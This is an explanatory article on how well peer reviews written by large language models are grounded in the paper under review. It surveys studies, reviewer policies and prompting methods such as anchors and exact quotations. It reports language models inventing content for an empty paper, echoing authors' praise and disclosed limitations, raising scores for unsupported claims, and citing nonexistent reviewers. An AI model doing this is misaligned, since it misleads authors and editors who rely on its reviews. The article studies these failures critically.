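# Evidence grounding in peer reviews written by large language models

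## What it means to ground a review in the paper

In peer review, independent experts judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Each reviewer writes a report, which typically summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions and recommends acceptance or rejection, often with a score. Editors or conference committees then decide. Reviewers are almost always unpaid, and many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

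Peer reviewers' load has risen steeply, above all in computer science, where conferences review full papers much as journals do in other fields. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a review in minutes. A machine-written review is one whose text a language model generated, regardless of who sends it. Evidence grounding is the effort to tie each criticism in such a review to something a reader can find, usually in the paper itself.

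To produce a review with a language model, someone gives the model the paper's text and instructions. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, built their instructions from each venue's reviewing guidelines and criteria. For the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose review form has separate fields, they had the model fill in one field at a time, showing it the fields it had already completed. For the journal *Nature Communications*, they asked for a single narrative report. The model returns prose, along with scores where the form includes them. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3,447 words per ICLR review, compared with 454 for the human reviewers.

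A language model writes in small pieces, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text before it. That text includes the paper, so much of what a good model writes about the paper is accurate. But a likely sentence can still be false. Complaints about missing comparisons are very common in published reviews, so that complaint is a likely continuation whether or not this paper has the gap. Plain generation also has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the paper, and the model may not have received the whole paper. The blogger r02b, in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, describes a review that objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model that wrote it could not read the figures.

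Machine-written reviews can still be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. A false sentence is arguably harder to notice in a review of that quality.

### An invented paper and three criticisms

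The following paper does not exist; its only purpose is to give the definitions something to work on. It presents LeafSort, a method for identifying plant species from photographs of leaves. LeafSort adds an "edge filter", which traces the outline of the leaf, to a standard image classifier. The authors test it on four datasets, and their one results table gives the percentage of photographs that each method identifies correctly:

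| Dataset | Standard classifier | LeafSort |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 81.0 | 84.2 |
| Forest | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| Garden | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| Coast | 70.2 | 74.6 |

The abstract contains the sentence "LeafSort improves accuracy on all four datasets." The experiments section includes the sentences "We chose all settings on validation images kept apart from the test images" and "We report accuracy on the test images." Appendix B, headed "Effect of the edge filter", reports that accuracy on Meadow falls from 84.2 to 81.9 without the filter. Researchers call an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its contribution an ablation, though the word doesn't appear in the paper.

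A machine-written review of LeafSort makes three criticisms:

- The Garden criticism: "The abstract claims a gain on all four datasets, but the results table shows a loss on Garden."
- The tuning criticism: "The authors tuned the method on the test images, so the reported accuracy is too high."
- The ablation criticism: "The paper has no ablation, so a reader cannot tell what the edge filter contributes."

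The Garden criticism is true, since 87.9 is less than 88.3. The tuning criticism is false because the sentence about validation images contradicts it. The ablation criticism is an absence claim, a claim that the paper lacks something, and Appendix B refutes it.

### Five kinds of statement

The statements in a review need different kinds of checks. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a review into summary, critique, suggestion and decision, which are roughly the fields of a conference review form. Sorting the statements by the evidence that could settle them is more useful for verifying a review, and it gives five kinds.

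Descriptions of the paper are the easiest statements in a review to ground. A reader can check "The authors test LeafSort on four datasets" against a single passage or table in the paper, without any other source.

A claim that something in the paper is wrong needs a passage and an inference from it. For the Garden criticism, the inference is just a comparison of a number in the abstract with one in the table. For an alleged gap in a proof, the passage shows only where the supposed gap is, and someone still has to work through the mathematics. Other claims of error require redoing a calculation or rerunning the code.

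A reviewer cannot prove an absence claim, such as that a paper lacks an ablation, by quoting the paper. Only a search of the whole paper, including appendices and supplementary files, can make the claim probable, and a single passage can refute it. Real reviews contain mistakes much like the invented one. In *What to do about AI referee reports*, the economist Gans says one sign of a machine-written review is a complaint that formal proofs are missing when they are in the appendix.

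Claims about outside literature, such as "an earlier method already filters leaf outlines", can't be verified from the submitted paper, which can at most show whether the earlier work is cited. The reader has to check whether that work exists and whether it contains what the review attributes to it. Fichtl and colleagues switched web search off so that the models could not look up the real reviews or decisions. Without web search, anything a model writes about other people's research comes from its training or from the paper's own account of the field.

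No passage in a paper can settle a value judgement, such as that the contribution is small or that the paper deserves a 4. A reader can only check the reasons the reviewer gives, which will be statements of the other four kinds. Machine-written judgements do not always follow from the reasons given with them. Yuan and colleagues had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions, and then decide on acceptance. The written stages were fairly consistent with one another, but they did not consistently support the decisions. The main analysis used a small open model, so the size of the mismatch may differ in the strongest systems.

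Suggestions don't need their own category, because "add an ablation" is only as well grounded as the absence claim behind it. They do make reviews longer. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 proposed an action for every weakness it raised, while human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. A single sentence can also contain several kinds of claim. "Without an ablation, the modest gains are unconvincing" contains an absence claim, a description and a value judgement, and only the first two can be true or false of the paper. Researchers who check reviews therefore usually start by splitting them into criticisms, each a separate objection to one aspect of the paper. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5's reviews split into a median of 36 points, compared with 11 for human reviews.

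### Grounding, false positives, precision and recall

Whether a criticism is grounded in the paper is separate from whether it is correct. If the review backed the tuning criticism with the quotation "We report accuracy on the test images," a reader could find that sentence word for word in the paper, but it would not support the criticism, because test images are meant for reporting results. The Garden criticism would be just as true if the reviewer had mentioned no table, but the authors would have to search for the evidence themselves.

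An unsupported claim, which many researchers call a hallucination, is a factual statement in a review that the paper contradicts or does not support. A false positive is a criticism that reports a fault the paper does not have. The tuning criticism is both. Praise can also be unsupported. "LeafSort gains on every dataset" misstates the table, but it is not a false positive because it reports no fault. A false positive can rest on accurate facts. For example, a reviewer might correctly note that accuracy on Coast is only 74.6 but wrongly conclude that the edge filter fails there, even though LeafSort beats the standard classifier on Coast by 4.4 points.

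Two ratios describe a review as a whole. Precision is the share of its criticisms that are correct, and recall is the share of the paper's real faults that it finds. Suppose a panel of experts has agreed on four real faults in the LeafSort paper, including the Garden discrepancy. The review above makes three criticisms, one of them correct, so its precision is 33% and its recall is 25%. A review with only the Garden criticism would have 100% precision and the same recall. A review with ten criticisms, three of them correct and each about a different fault, would have 30% precision and 75% recall, but the paper's authors would have to answer seven false objections. Requiring evidence mostly raises precision, by removing criticisms that can't be supported. It can lower recall when a true criticism is hard to support with a quotation, as when a review correctly says that something is missing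 from the paper.

Nobody has a complete list of a paper's faults, so published figures depend on what researchers use instead. Some plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer finds. Others use the human reviews as the reference. Yuan and colleagues split the human and model reviews into individual weaknesses and match those with similar wording, so their precision measures agreement with human reviewers and falls when the model makes a correct criticism that no human raised.

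### How common machine-written reviews are

In a survey after ICML 2026, 662 of 1,311 responding reviewers (50.5%) had used a language model. Kim and colleagues ran the survey alongside a randomised experiment in which the conference banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. Among respondents, 22.5% of those under the ban had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported at least one use that their policy forbade.

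Most of this use falls short of a machine-written review. Users most often had a model polish text they had written themselves (73.8%) or help them understand the paper (66.5%). Under the permissive policy, 16.2% had a model draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The true shares may well be higher, because respondents were volunteers and the organisers left out anyone they had caught breaking the ban. Of the respondents, 41% held the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers.

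Detection software gives higher but less reliable estimates. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of machine text. It labelled as human-written only 48.2% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% of those from people assigned to the permissive policy. The rest include mixed texts, and classifiers often misclassify human reviews polished by a model as generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two classifiers on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as fully machine-generated, while the Sem-Detect classifier classed only 5% that way and put most of the difference in a middle class of human reviews refined by a model.

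Authors' complaints lend some weight to Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that 58 of 159,775 author comments from ICLR 2026 accused a specific review of being machine-generated. Pangram had independently flagged 50 of those reviews as fully generated, and for these the authors often pointed to concrete evidence such as citations to works that do not exist. Fifty-eight accusations are too few to show how many reviews were generated, and authors probably noticed the crudest cases. A fair reading is that between one in twenty and one in four reviews at one large conference were fully generated, and that a much larger group mixed human and machine writing. The evidence outside machine learning is thinner. The economist Gans guesses from his own experience that about half the journal reports he received in a year were substantially machine-generated.

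Conferences have also begun to commission such reviews. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers at its 2026 conference one review labelled as machine-written. Under AAAI's instructions, these reviews carried no rating or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has tested several systems and is deploying one that assesses soundness. The organisers of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, are showing machine-written reviews only to authors, after the authors have answered the human reviews. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes a comparison of the usefulness and factual accuracy of such reviews.

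Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors feedback on their manuscripts before they submit them. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, promise that the feedback stays private to the authors and plays no part in reviewing. After the tool's ICML trial, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results reported that it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

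The NeurIPS conference is running the trial that bears most directly on reviewers who work with a model. Under the terms published for 2026, the trial randomly assigns each participating reviewer one of three conditions for each paper: no assistance, open-ended access to a model with minimal guidance, or access with more structured guidance. Reviewers use the model inside OpenReview, the website where the reviewing takes place. The trial includes only reviewers who consent and papers whose authors consent. Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewer and model, along with the final review, and replace names with random strings.

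### What reviewer policies require

Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 111 venues in May 2026. Of 63 conferences in artificial intelligence and language processing, 32 allowed some use, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. Medical journals were stricter: 28 of 48 prohibited it and 18 allowed some use, but 15 of those 18 forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript. That restriction protects confidentiality, but a model without the manuscript can't check a reviewer's sentences against the paper, though it can still polish them. NeurIPS also bars reviewers from sharing submissions with any model it has not approved.

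ICML ran two policies side by side in 2026. Authors could insist on reviewers who used no language model, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Under the more permissive policy, reviewers could put the paper into a privacy-protecting model, ask it clarifying questions, and use it to search for related work and polish the finished text. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers used a model for 795 reviews after agreeing not to, and that ICML enforced the ban by rejecting 497 papers. They did not assess the quality of those reviews.

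Reviewers at ICML are responsible for everything in their reviews under either policy, and hallucinated content can bring disciplinary action. ICLR (2025) treated very poor reviews with false claims or hallucinated references as breaches of its code of ethics, which could lead to the rejection of the reviewers' own papers. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who generates or edits any part of a review with a model to disclose it and to submit both the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation. The requirement lets the chairs see which criticisms began with the reviewer, though those criticisms can also be wrong.

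QIP, a quantum information conference, states the duty to check most plainly. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* requires disclosure and obliges reviewers to verify independently any machine analysis they rely on. In the ICML survey, 83.7% of model users said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. Reviewers decide for themselves how to check. ICML's example workflow includes parenthetical advice to watch for embellishments and hallucinations.

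## What goes wrong when a model is simply asked for a review

Most of the evidence about invented or empty content in machine-written reviews comes from experiments that gave the model few or no rules about evidence. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test set for programs that detect false statements in reviews, cites three such studies to show that the risk is real. The newest model in those studies dates from early 2025. Later work shows which failures newer models still have.

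### Reviews of missing papers

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three existing reviewing systems in *Are We There Yet?* One of them, LLM Review, extracts a paper's text and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single request, asking for the paper's significance and novelty, reasons to accept it, reasons to reject it, and suggestions. The other two were AgentReview and the reviewing component of AI Scientist, a system for automating research.

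They gave each system an empty paper. LLM Review returned a fluent review that credited the paper with a novel methodology and good writing. AgentReview and AI Scientist both recognised that the paper was empty. Ye and colleagues then added real text in steps and compared the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Text supplied | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
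| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

The ratings barely changed when the model did not receive the methods and results. This is weaker evidence that the model invents content than the empty-paper review is, because an abstract and introduction contain a good deal of information about a paper. But an editor could not tell from a rating of 5.76 that the model had not received most of the paper.

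No one seems to have published a repeat of the empty-paper test on 2026 models. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes a system that received only a paper's title and gave a response irrelevant to the paper. *ReviewGuard* (2026) covers only ratings. Its model, trained to favour papers with lasting impact, ranked 1,000 papers almost as well from titles and abstracts (rank correlation 0.741, where 1 is a perfect ordering) as from fuller text (0.776).

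Even when given the whole paper, newer models sometimes make the opposite mistake and report that part of it is missing. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists' written comments described 260 weaknesses in the reviews, and in 37 of these the model had called something absent that the paper contains. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate-model data, although the methods section describes the correction and gives its equation.

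These models had instructions to support each criticism with quotations, and Claude supported its objection with a real quotation from another passage. So the error can occur even when the instructions require evidence. The 37 comments don't show how often it occurs, because the scientists commented only where they chose to.

### Limitations and praise taken from the authors

Ye and colleagues collected 500 papers that end with a paragraph on their own limitations and measured how many key points each review shared with that paragraph. The model's reviews matched the stated limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. In one example, the authors had admitted that they relied on a single benchmark, had not tested the larger versions of a model, and could not explain why their method worked. The model's review listed all three as weaknesses. Three open models they also tested repeated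 disclosed limitations more than human reviewers did.

A limitation repeated from the paper is usually true and easy to trace to the text, so it passes any test of grounding but gives the editor no new information. Human reviewers may repeat such limitations less often partly out of politeness, since they have little reason to criticize authors for a fault they have already admitted. Ye and colleagues are more concerned that authors could steer the review by admitting to small faults they know how to fix.

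Models also repeat authors' praise of their own work. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus each review 20 papers on language processing, half of them accepted and half rejected. The submission was merely rephrased in 53.2% of the sentences under "strengths". Most of the rest drew on the abstract and introduction, where authors make their best case. Human reviewers had disputed 34.5% of these strengths for accepted papers and 51.9% for rejected ones. The models praised the writing of every paper, including the 15% that both the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer, who weighs the reviews, had found unclear.

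That comparison assumes human reviewers are right, but sometimes they aren't. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* reports a more direct test. After exaggerated claims without data were added to a paper's abstract and conclusion, the model's scores for the paper went up.

Newer models can still praise without checking. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) quotes a review in which Gemini 2.5 Pro called a paper "technically flawless". GPT-5, with the same instructions, was much harsher on average, so the fault varies a lot between models. Fichtl and colleagues found a cruder failure when they had a Llama model review papers from *Nature Communications*. Five of its 31 reviews broke down into strings of short compliments with no evidence, and one ended with 64 compliments in a row.

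### Criticisms that fit any paper

The review comment "The authors should test more datasets and discuss computational cost" would suit the invented LeafSort paper and thousands of real ones. Du and colleagues looked for such comments by having experienced researchers judge reviews sentence by sentence. A sentence counted as deficient if it misread the paper, offered nothing constructive, was overly subjective, or alleged a fault without evidence. The annotators found 14.0% of the models' sentences deficient, compared with 6.3% of the sentences in human reviews of 100 papers. All 60 machine-written reviews contained at least one deficient sentence. Different annotators judged the two sets, which may explain some of the gap.

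The most common fault in the models' deficient sentences was asking for work outside the paper's scope, such as further tasks or languages. This accounted for 30.5% of their deficient sentences, compared with 4.4% of humans'. Statements with no support in the paper made up 7.6% of the models' deficient sentences, or about 1% of everything they wrote. Human reviewers overlooked something the paper states slightly more often than the models did (1.2% of all sentences against 0.8%).

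Models wrote more deficient sentences about accepted papers (17.7%) than about rejected ones (10.1%), while human reviewers showed the reverse pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that models raise much the same complaints whatever the paper's quality, so the complaints are more often wrong when the paper is good.

They also measured sameness directly. Each sentence in a review gets the score

log(*n* / *O*) × log(*m* / *R*)

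where *n* is the number of sentences in the review, *O* is roughly how many of them resemble this one, *m* is the number of papers, and *R* is roughly how many of the papers' reviews contain a similar sentence. A sentence that recurs word for word in the reviews of all 20 papers scores zero, because log(20/20) is zero. Averaged over whole reviews, human reviewers scored 6.04, Claude 3 Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34.

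The same pattern appears at a much larger scale in reviews from ICLR 2026, where *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that fully machine-generated reviews were more similar across papers than human ones. In the study of *Nature* papers, 46 of the scientists' comments complained of overly harsh or out-of-scope demands, and 24 complained of vague or wordy reviews. Reviews from newer models are more specific to each paper but still contain excessive demands.

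### CLAIMCHECK

A criticism can be specific and still not address any claim the paper makes. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden et al., 2025) introduces a dataset for testing whether criticisms address a paper's claims. It contains 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2023 and 2024. Accepted papers were unsuitable because NeurIPS publishes their final versions, not the versions the reviewers read.

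The annotators were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students or full-time researchers in the field. They first marked each passage in a review that disputed a claim in the paper. For each marked weakness, they went through a list of the paper's claims extracted by GPT-4o and chose those whose truth the weakness directly disputed, or typed in a claim that GPT-4o had missed. Finally, they labelled the weakness by type (insufficient evidence, contradictory evidence, novelty, clarity, related work or other) and rated how subjective and how well founded it was.

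They found 168 weaknesses and could link 120 to at least one claim. The other 48 were human criticisms that seemed to dispute a claim, but an expert could not identify which one. Even experts often disagreed. When several annotated the same five reviews, their choices of claims had an average overlap score of 45.8 out of 100, or 28.5 if only exact matches counted.

The dataset supports three tasks, which Ou and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1.

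In the claim association task, a model reads a weakness that a reviewer identified and must pick out the claims that the weakness disputes. All four models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. On the full dataset, o1 scored highest, but its score was still low.

In the labelling and editing task, the model classifies a reviewer's weakness and may rewrite it to be more specific. The models classified well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the expert and 0 is chance, o1 scored 94.9 for spotting complaints about novelty and 70.6 for complaints about insufficient evidence. They did worse at rewriting. Two judges compared 20 rewrites from each model with the originals, without knowing which was which, and most often called it a tie. Some rewrites removed line numbers and quotation marks, which made the disputed claim harder to find.

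The claim verification task comes closest to real reviewing. The model receives a claim, along with the paper and related work, and has to find the weakness itself. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had found the same fault as the human reviewer. The table gives percentages for the editing and verification tasks:

| Model | Original more specific | Rewrite more specific | Same fault as reviewer | Similar fault | Different fault |
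|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 85.9 |
| o3-mini | 7.5 | 30.0 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 80.5 |
| o1 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 83.0 |

A model that finds a different fault from the one a human reviewer found isn't necessarily wrong, as Ou and colleagues acknowledge. Human reviewers also differ from one another, and in the *Nature* study only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review. The comparison with CLAIMCHECK is loose, because its models were given the claim to attack, but there is no human score on the same task. The stronger evidence is in the output itself, where Ou and colleagues found the model-written weaknesses overly generic. In some, the model denied that the paper discussed the claim at all.

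### When a person supplies the judgement

The CLAIMCHECK models did much better when a human had already found the fault. That suggests dividing the work so that the reviewer states the judgement and the model looks for support. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) reports a trial of this approach with six doctoral students, who reviewed 14 papers. A student typed a short claim, such as that the paper's novelty was good, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B offered several fuller comments. The students accepted a comment immediately in 72.8% of 81 cases, accepted one after revision in 11.1%, and rejected the result in 16.1%.

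Acceptance shows only that the reviewer was satisfied. To examine the evidence on a larger scale, Lu and colleagues replaced the students with topic labels taken from real human reviews ("novelty, strength") and had OpenAI's o3-mini inspect the comments that twelve open models wrote. The inspection has several steps:

1. If the comment needs no evidence, for instance because it says something is missing, o3-mini labels it "not applicable".
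2. If any part of the evidence does not exist in the paper or misrepresents it, the label is "hallucinated".
3. Otherwise o3-mini compares the evidence with the human review. Evidence that resembles the human reviewer's is a "match", other adequate support is "sufficient", and vague or irrelevant support is "insufficient".

Of the 1,104 comments that reached this check, 679 (62%) passed. Pass rates ranged from 44% for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 66% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-OSS-120B at 63%. The published counts combine fabricated and insufficient evidence, so the 38% that failed is an upper limit on detected fabrication. When Lu and colleagues told the models to replace the faulty evidence, 41% of the second attempts passed.

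These figures are rough. On the evidence check, o3-mini agreed with each of two human evaluators 72% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 83% of the time. The models also were not asked for quotations or page references. Still, the judgements came from people who had read the papers, so support for them should usually have existed, and the models often failed to provide it.

### Likely causes

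The experiments document these failures but only partly explain them. A tendency to repeat common review phrases would account for the empty-paper review and the repeated sentences, but none of these researchers traced a phrase back to the training data. Du and colleagues' instructions included two sample reviews of other papers, which could have made the reviews more alike, but CLAIMCHECK's models produced generic output without any samples. Model size also matters. Given the same judgements, Qwen3-1.7B wrote broad complaints, while Qwen3-32B referred to details of the paper.

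Review forms may add pressure to invent comments, because a model with nothing to say under a heading may write something plausible. LLM Review always asks for reasons to accept, and Du and colleagues told their models to cover every heading, including clarity. None of these studies tested the effect of the form by varying it, for example by letting the model leave a field blank. AI Scientist and AgentReview recognised the empty paper although they are also built to produce reviews, so a request for a review does not force a model to invent one.

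Lost text is the best explanation for false reports that something is missing from a paper, but it is untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* attributes these errors to summarisation. When the paper, supplementary files, code and search results exceed what the model can hold, the study's reviewing systems summarise them and lose details. The study did not compare errors before and after such a summary. A short paper that fits into the model's input would be a useful control, since false reports of missing content there would need another explanation.

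## Instructions to use only stated evidence and to cite it

The easiest way to reduce invented criticisms is to add an evidence rule to the model's instructions. The rule states what may count as support for a statement in the review, and it can be as short as a sentence. In published prompts, evidence rules range from a single line telling the model not to invent things to a fixed format that requires quotations with every criticism.

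### Bans on invention

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open models review papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS, with the instruction "DO NOT hallucinate and produce new information." In principle this covers all five kinds of statement, but it gives the model no step to carry out, such as comparing its finished sentences with the paper.

The wording is also loose. A good review contains a lot of new information, such as the Garden criticism, which appears nowhere in the LeafSort paper. Other instructions can conflict with the ban. In one experiment, Akella and colleagues gave the models only a title, abstract and keywords, but the prompt still described the task as analysing "the entire manuscript".

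They mainly compared the models' ratings with human ratings and later citations, which provides little evidence about whether the ban works. A follow-up experiment kept the ban and added scoring guidance, such as that only 5% of papers deserve an 8 or more. With that guidance and more reasoning effort, the average rating error of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points. So concrete instructions can change a review, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the guidance from that of the extra reasoning.

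### Limits on what the model may infer

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule. Its system first lists a paper's claims, and the prompt for this step includes "Do not infer results absent from the paper." The model must also give each claim's location and keep the conditions that limit it. For LeafSort, a model that follows the rule would not list "the gains are statistically significant", because the LeafSort paper reports no significance test.

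The rule suits descriptions of the paper, which should add nothing to its content. It would make a whole review worse, because most claims of error, including the Garden criticism, require inference. Yue and colleagues ask for inferences in their later steps.

A related rule restricts the model to notes from an earlier step. *TreeReview* (2025) describes a system that splits a review into a tree of questions and combines the answers. When combining them, the model must "Use only the provided sub-Q&A pairs" and back each insight with a quotation, section reference or data point from those answers. This keeps outside facts out of the combined answer, but a wrong answer to a small question becomes permitted evidence for a larger one. And if no question led the model to LeafSort's Appendix B, the ablation criticism can be false even when the model follows the rule.

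Telling a model to use only the paper mainly affects its claims about outside literature. The instruction should reduce invented references, but it also discourages the model from pointing out real work that the authors failed to cite. Fichtl and colleagues told their models "Use only the provided context. Do not hallucinate." and gave them no web search. Additional citations made up 4% of the changes that human reviewers recommended and 1% or less of those that each of the three models recommended.

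### Anchors

Stricter rules make the model show where its evidence is. *REVIEWGROUNDER* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires a "verifiable anchor" for every major criticism. The anchor can be a section name, a table or figure number, an equation or algorithm, a dataset or metric name, or a quotation of at most 20 words.

Anchors help most with descriptions and claims of error, because they show the authors where to look, but they don't supply the reasoning. "LeafSort overfits on Meadow" meets the rule because it names a dataset, Meadow. "The gains in the results table are unimpressive" also meets it, though it is still a value judgement.

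Li and colleagues print a review that their system wrote of SEA, a method for making language models cheaper to run. The review lists seven weaknesses, all of them claims that the paper lacks something, such as an experiment, a comparison or a technical detail. To support its claim that the paper omits the details of a component, the review cites Section 3.1. The details would normally be there, but that anchor can't show that they are missing from the appendix. Some anchors are also useless to an author. "Fig. exp.figure.complexity" looks like a label from the paper's source file, and "Related-work summaries", cited for one weakness, are the system's own notes.

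Even so, the review is far more specific than the comparison review by DeepReviewer, a model trained to write reviews. DeepReviewer wrote that the paper "lacks a clear and detailed explanation". It also endorsed points made by "reviewer 1" and "reviewer 3", who did not exist.

### Exact quotations

The prompt in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of *Nature*-family papers, has the most demanding format. Each criticism consists of a claim and its evidence, which must be "Exact sentences from the main paper or supplementary materials", exact code from the authors' files, or exact sentences from other works, with a link. After each quotation, the model writes five to seven sentences explaining why the passage is a problem. It may make at most five criticisms, and none if it finds no significant fault.

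The explanation matters as much as the quotation because it lets a reader check the inference. In one printed example, the model criticizes a paper on simulating molecules for leaving its central calculation unprotected against numerical failure. The first quotation describes the calculation and shows nothing wrong. The second is a line of the paper's code that passes a matrix to a standard solver without checking it. The third, from the solver's documentation, warns that some matrices cause errors. Together the quotations make a reasonable case, which depends mostly on the code.

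This format also covers claims about outside literature, since the models could search the web and had to quote what they found. It still can't prove a claim that something is absent, as Claude Opus 4.5's false objection about climate data showed. The experts judged between 14% and 18% of the three models' criticisms incorrect or unclear. The prompt permits a review with no criticisms but asks for at least five entries in the list of literature, which could encourage a model to pad its evidence.

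Judging whether a passage supports a criticism is harder than finding the passage. *Peerify* (2026) tests how well models verify claims in peer reviews. The best model correctly judged 86.6% of claims taken directly from the paper, where the evidence is explicit. On a harder set, which requires piecing together scattered evidence and working out what the reviewer meant, no model exceeded 44.2%.

### Turning an unsupported point into a question

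Li and colleagues also tell the model that if it finds no support for a statement, it must "convert the statement into a question or a suggestion for clarification" and not assert that something is absent. In two earlier steps of their system, if the model finds no evidence, it must record the evidence as "not_found_in_text" and go no further.

This is the most sensible rule for absence claims, because a model's failure to find an ablation doesn't show that the paper lacks one. Under the rule, the ablation criticism of LeafSort becomes "Did the authors measure the effect of the edge filter?", and the authors can point to Appendix B. *EGTR-Review* (2026) applies the same idea to outside literature. Its system writes cautious questions instead of firm judgements when it has only titles, abstracts or citation records for related work.

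Rephrasing criticisms as questions has drawbacks. A review's precision can rise simply because its false criticisms have become questions, which nobody counts as false positives even though the authors still have to answer them. Some questions also contain a false claim, as "Why did the authors tune on the test images?" does if they didn't. And when a paper has no ablation, an editor may give a polite question less weight than a plain criticism.

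The rule also works only if the model notices that it has no support. In the SEA review, the model apparently treated a section number as support and asserted the absence.

### How ReviewGrounder works

ReviewGrounder, the system that Li and colleagues built around these rules, writes a review first and looks for evidence afterwards:

1. The drafter, a 14-billion-parameter model called Phi-4 that they trained on ICLR papers and reviews, writes a complete review. They expect it to pick up the format and phrasing of reviews more than careful reasoning.
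2. The literature searcher turns the submission into three to five search phrases and looks for papers from 2023 onwards in the Semantic Scholar database. A ranking model keeps the ten most relevant, and the searcher summarises how each relates to the submission.
3. The insight miner compares the draft's statements about the method with the paper. It lists those that are false, incomplete or vague and suggests replacements with anchors.
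4. The result analyzer does the same for datasets, baselines, metrics and results.
5. The aggregator combines everything into the final review. It must correct or delete any statement that the miner or analyzer marked as false, and add anchors to the major criticisms. Otherwise it keeps as much of the draft as possible.

GPT-OSS-120B performs every step after the draft except the ranking. The aggregator has a separate rule for outside literature. It may mention a related paper only as something the search found, and may not claim that the submission cites the paper unless the submission's text does.

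To test the system, Li and colleagues built ReviewBench from about 1,300 ICLR papers. For each paper, one model merges the human reviews, and GPT-OSS-120B then writes a checklist of what a good review should contain. GPT-OSS-120B also scores the reviews against the checklist, giving 0 to 2 points on each of seven dimensions: accuracy about the core contribution, interpretation of results, comparison with other work, evidence-based critique, clarity of criticism, completeness and constructive tone. The eighth dimension, false or contradictory claims, runs from −2 to 0, so the maximum total is 14.

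| System | Evidence-based critique | False or contradictory claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 7.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | −0.15 | 7.80 |
| AI Scientist (GPT-4.1) | 0.08 | −0.09 | 7.09 |
| DeepReviewer (14B) | 0.35 | −0.19 | 7.90 |
| ReviewGrounder | 1.48 | −0.12 | 10.77 |
| ReviewGrounder, Qwen3-8B after the draft | 0.15 | −0.21 | 6.59 |

The gain in evidence-based critique is very large, but a high score on this dimension shows mainly that the model followed the anchor rule. The rule requires criticisms to refer to specific sections, equations, tables or figures, and reviews score higher on this dimension when they do. The aggregator's instructions even list the eight dimensions as its objectives.

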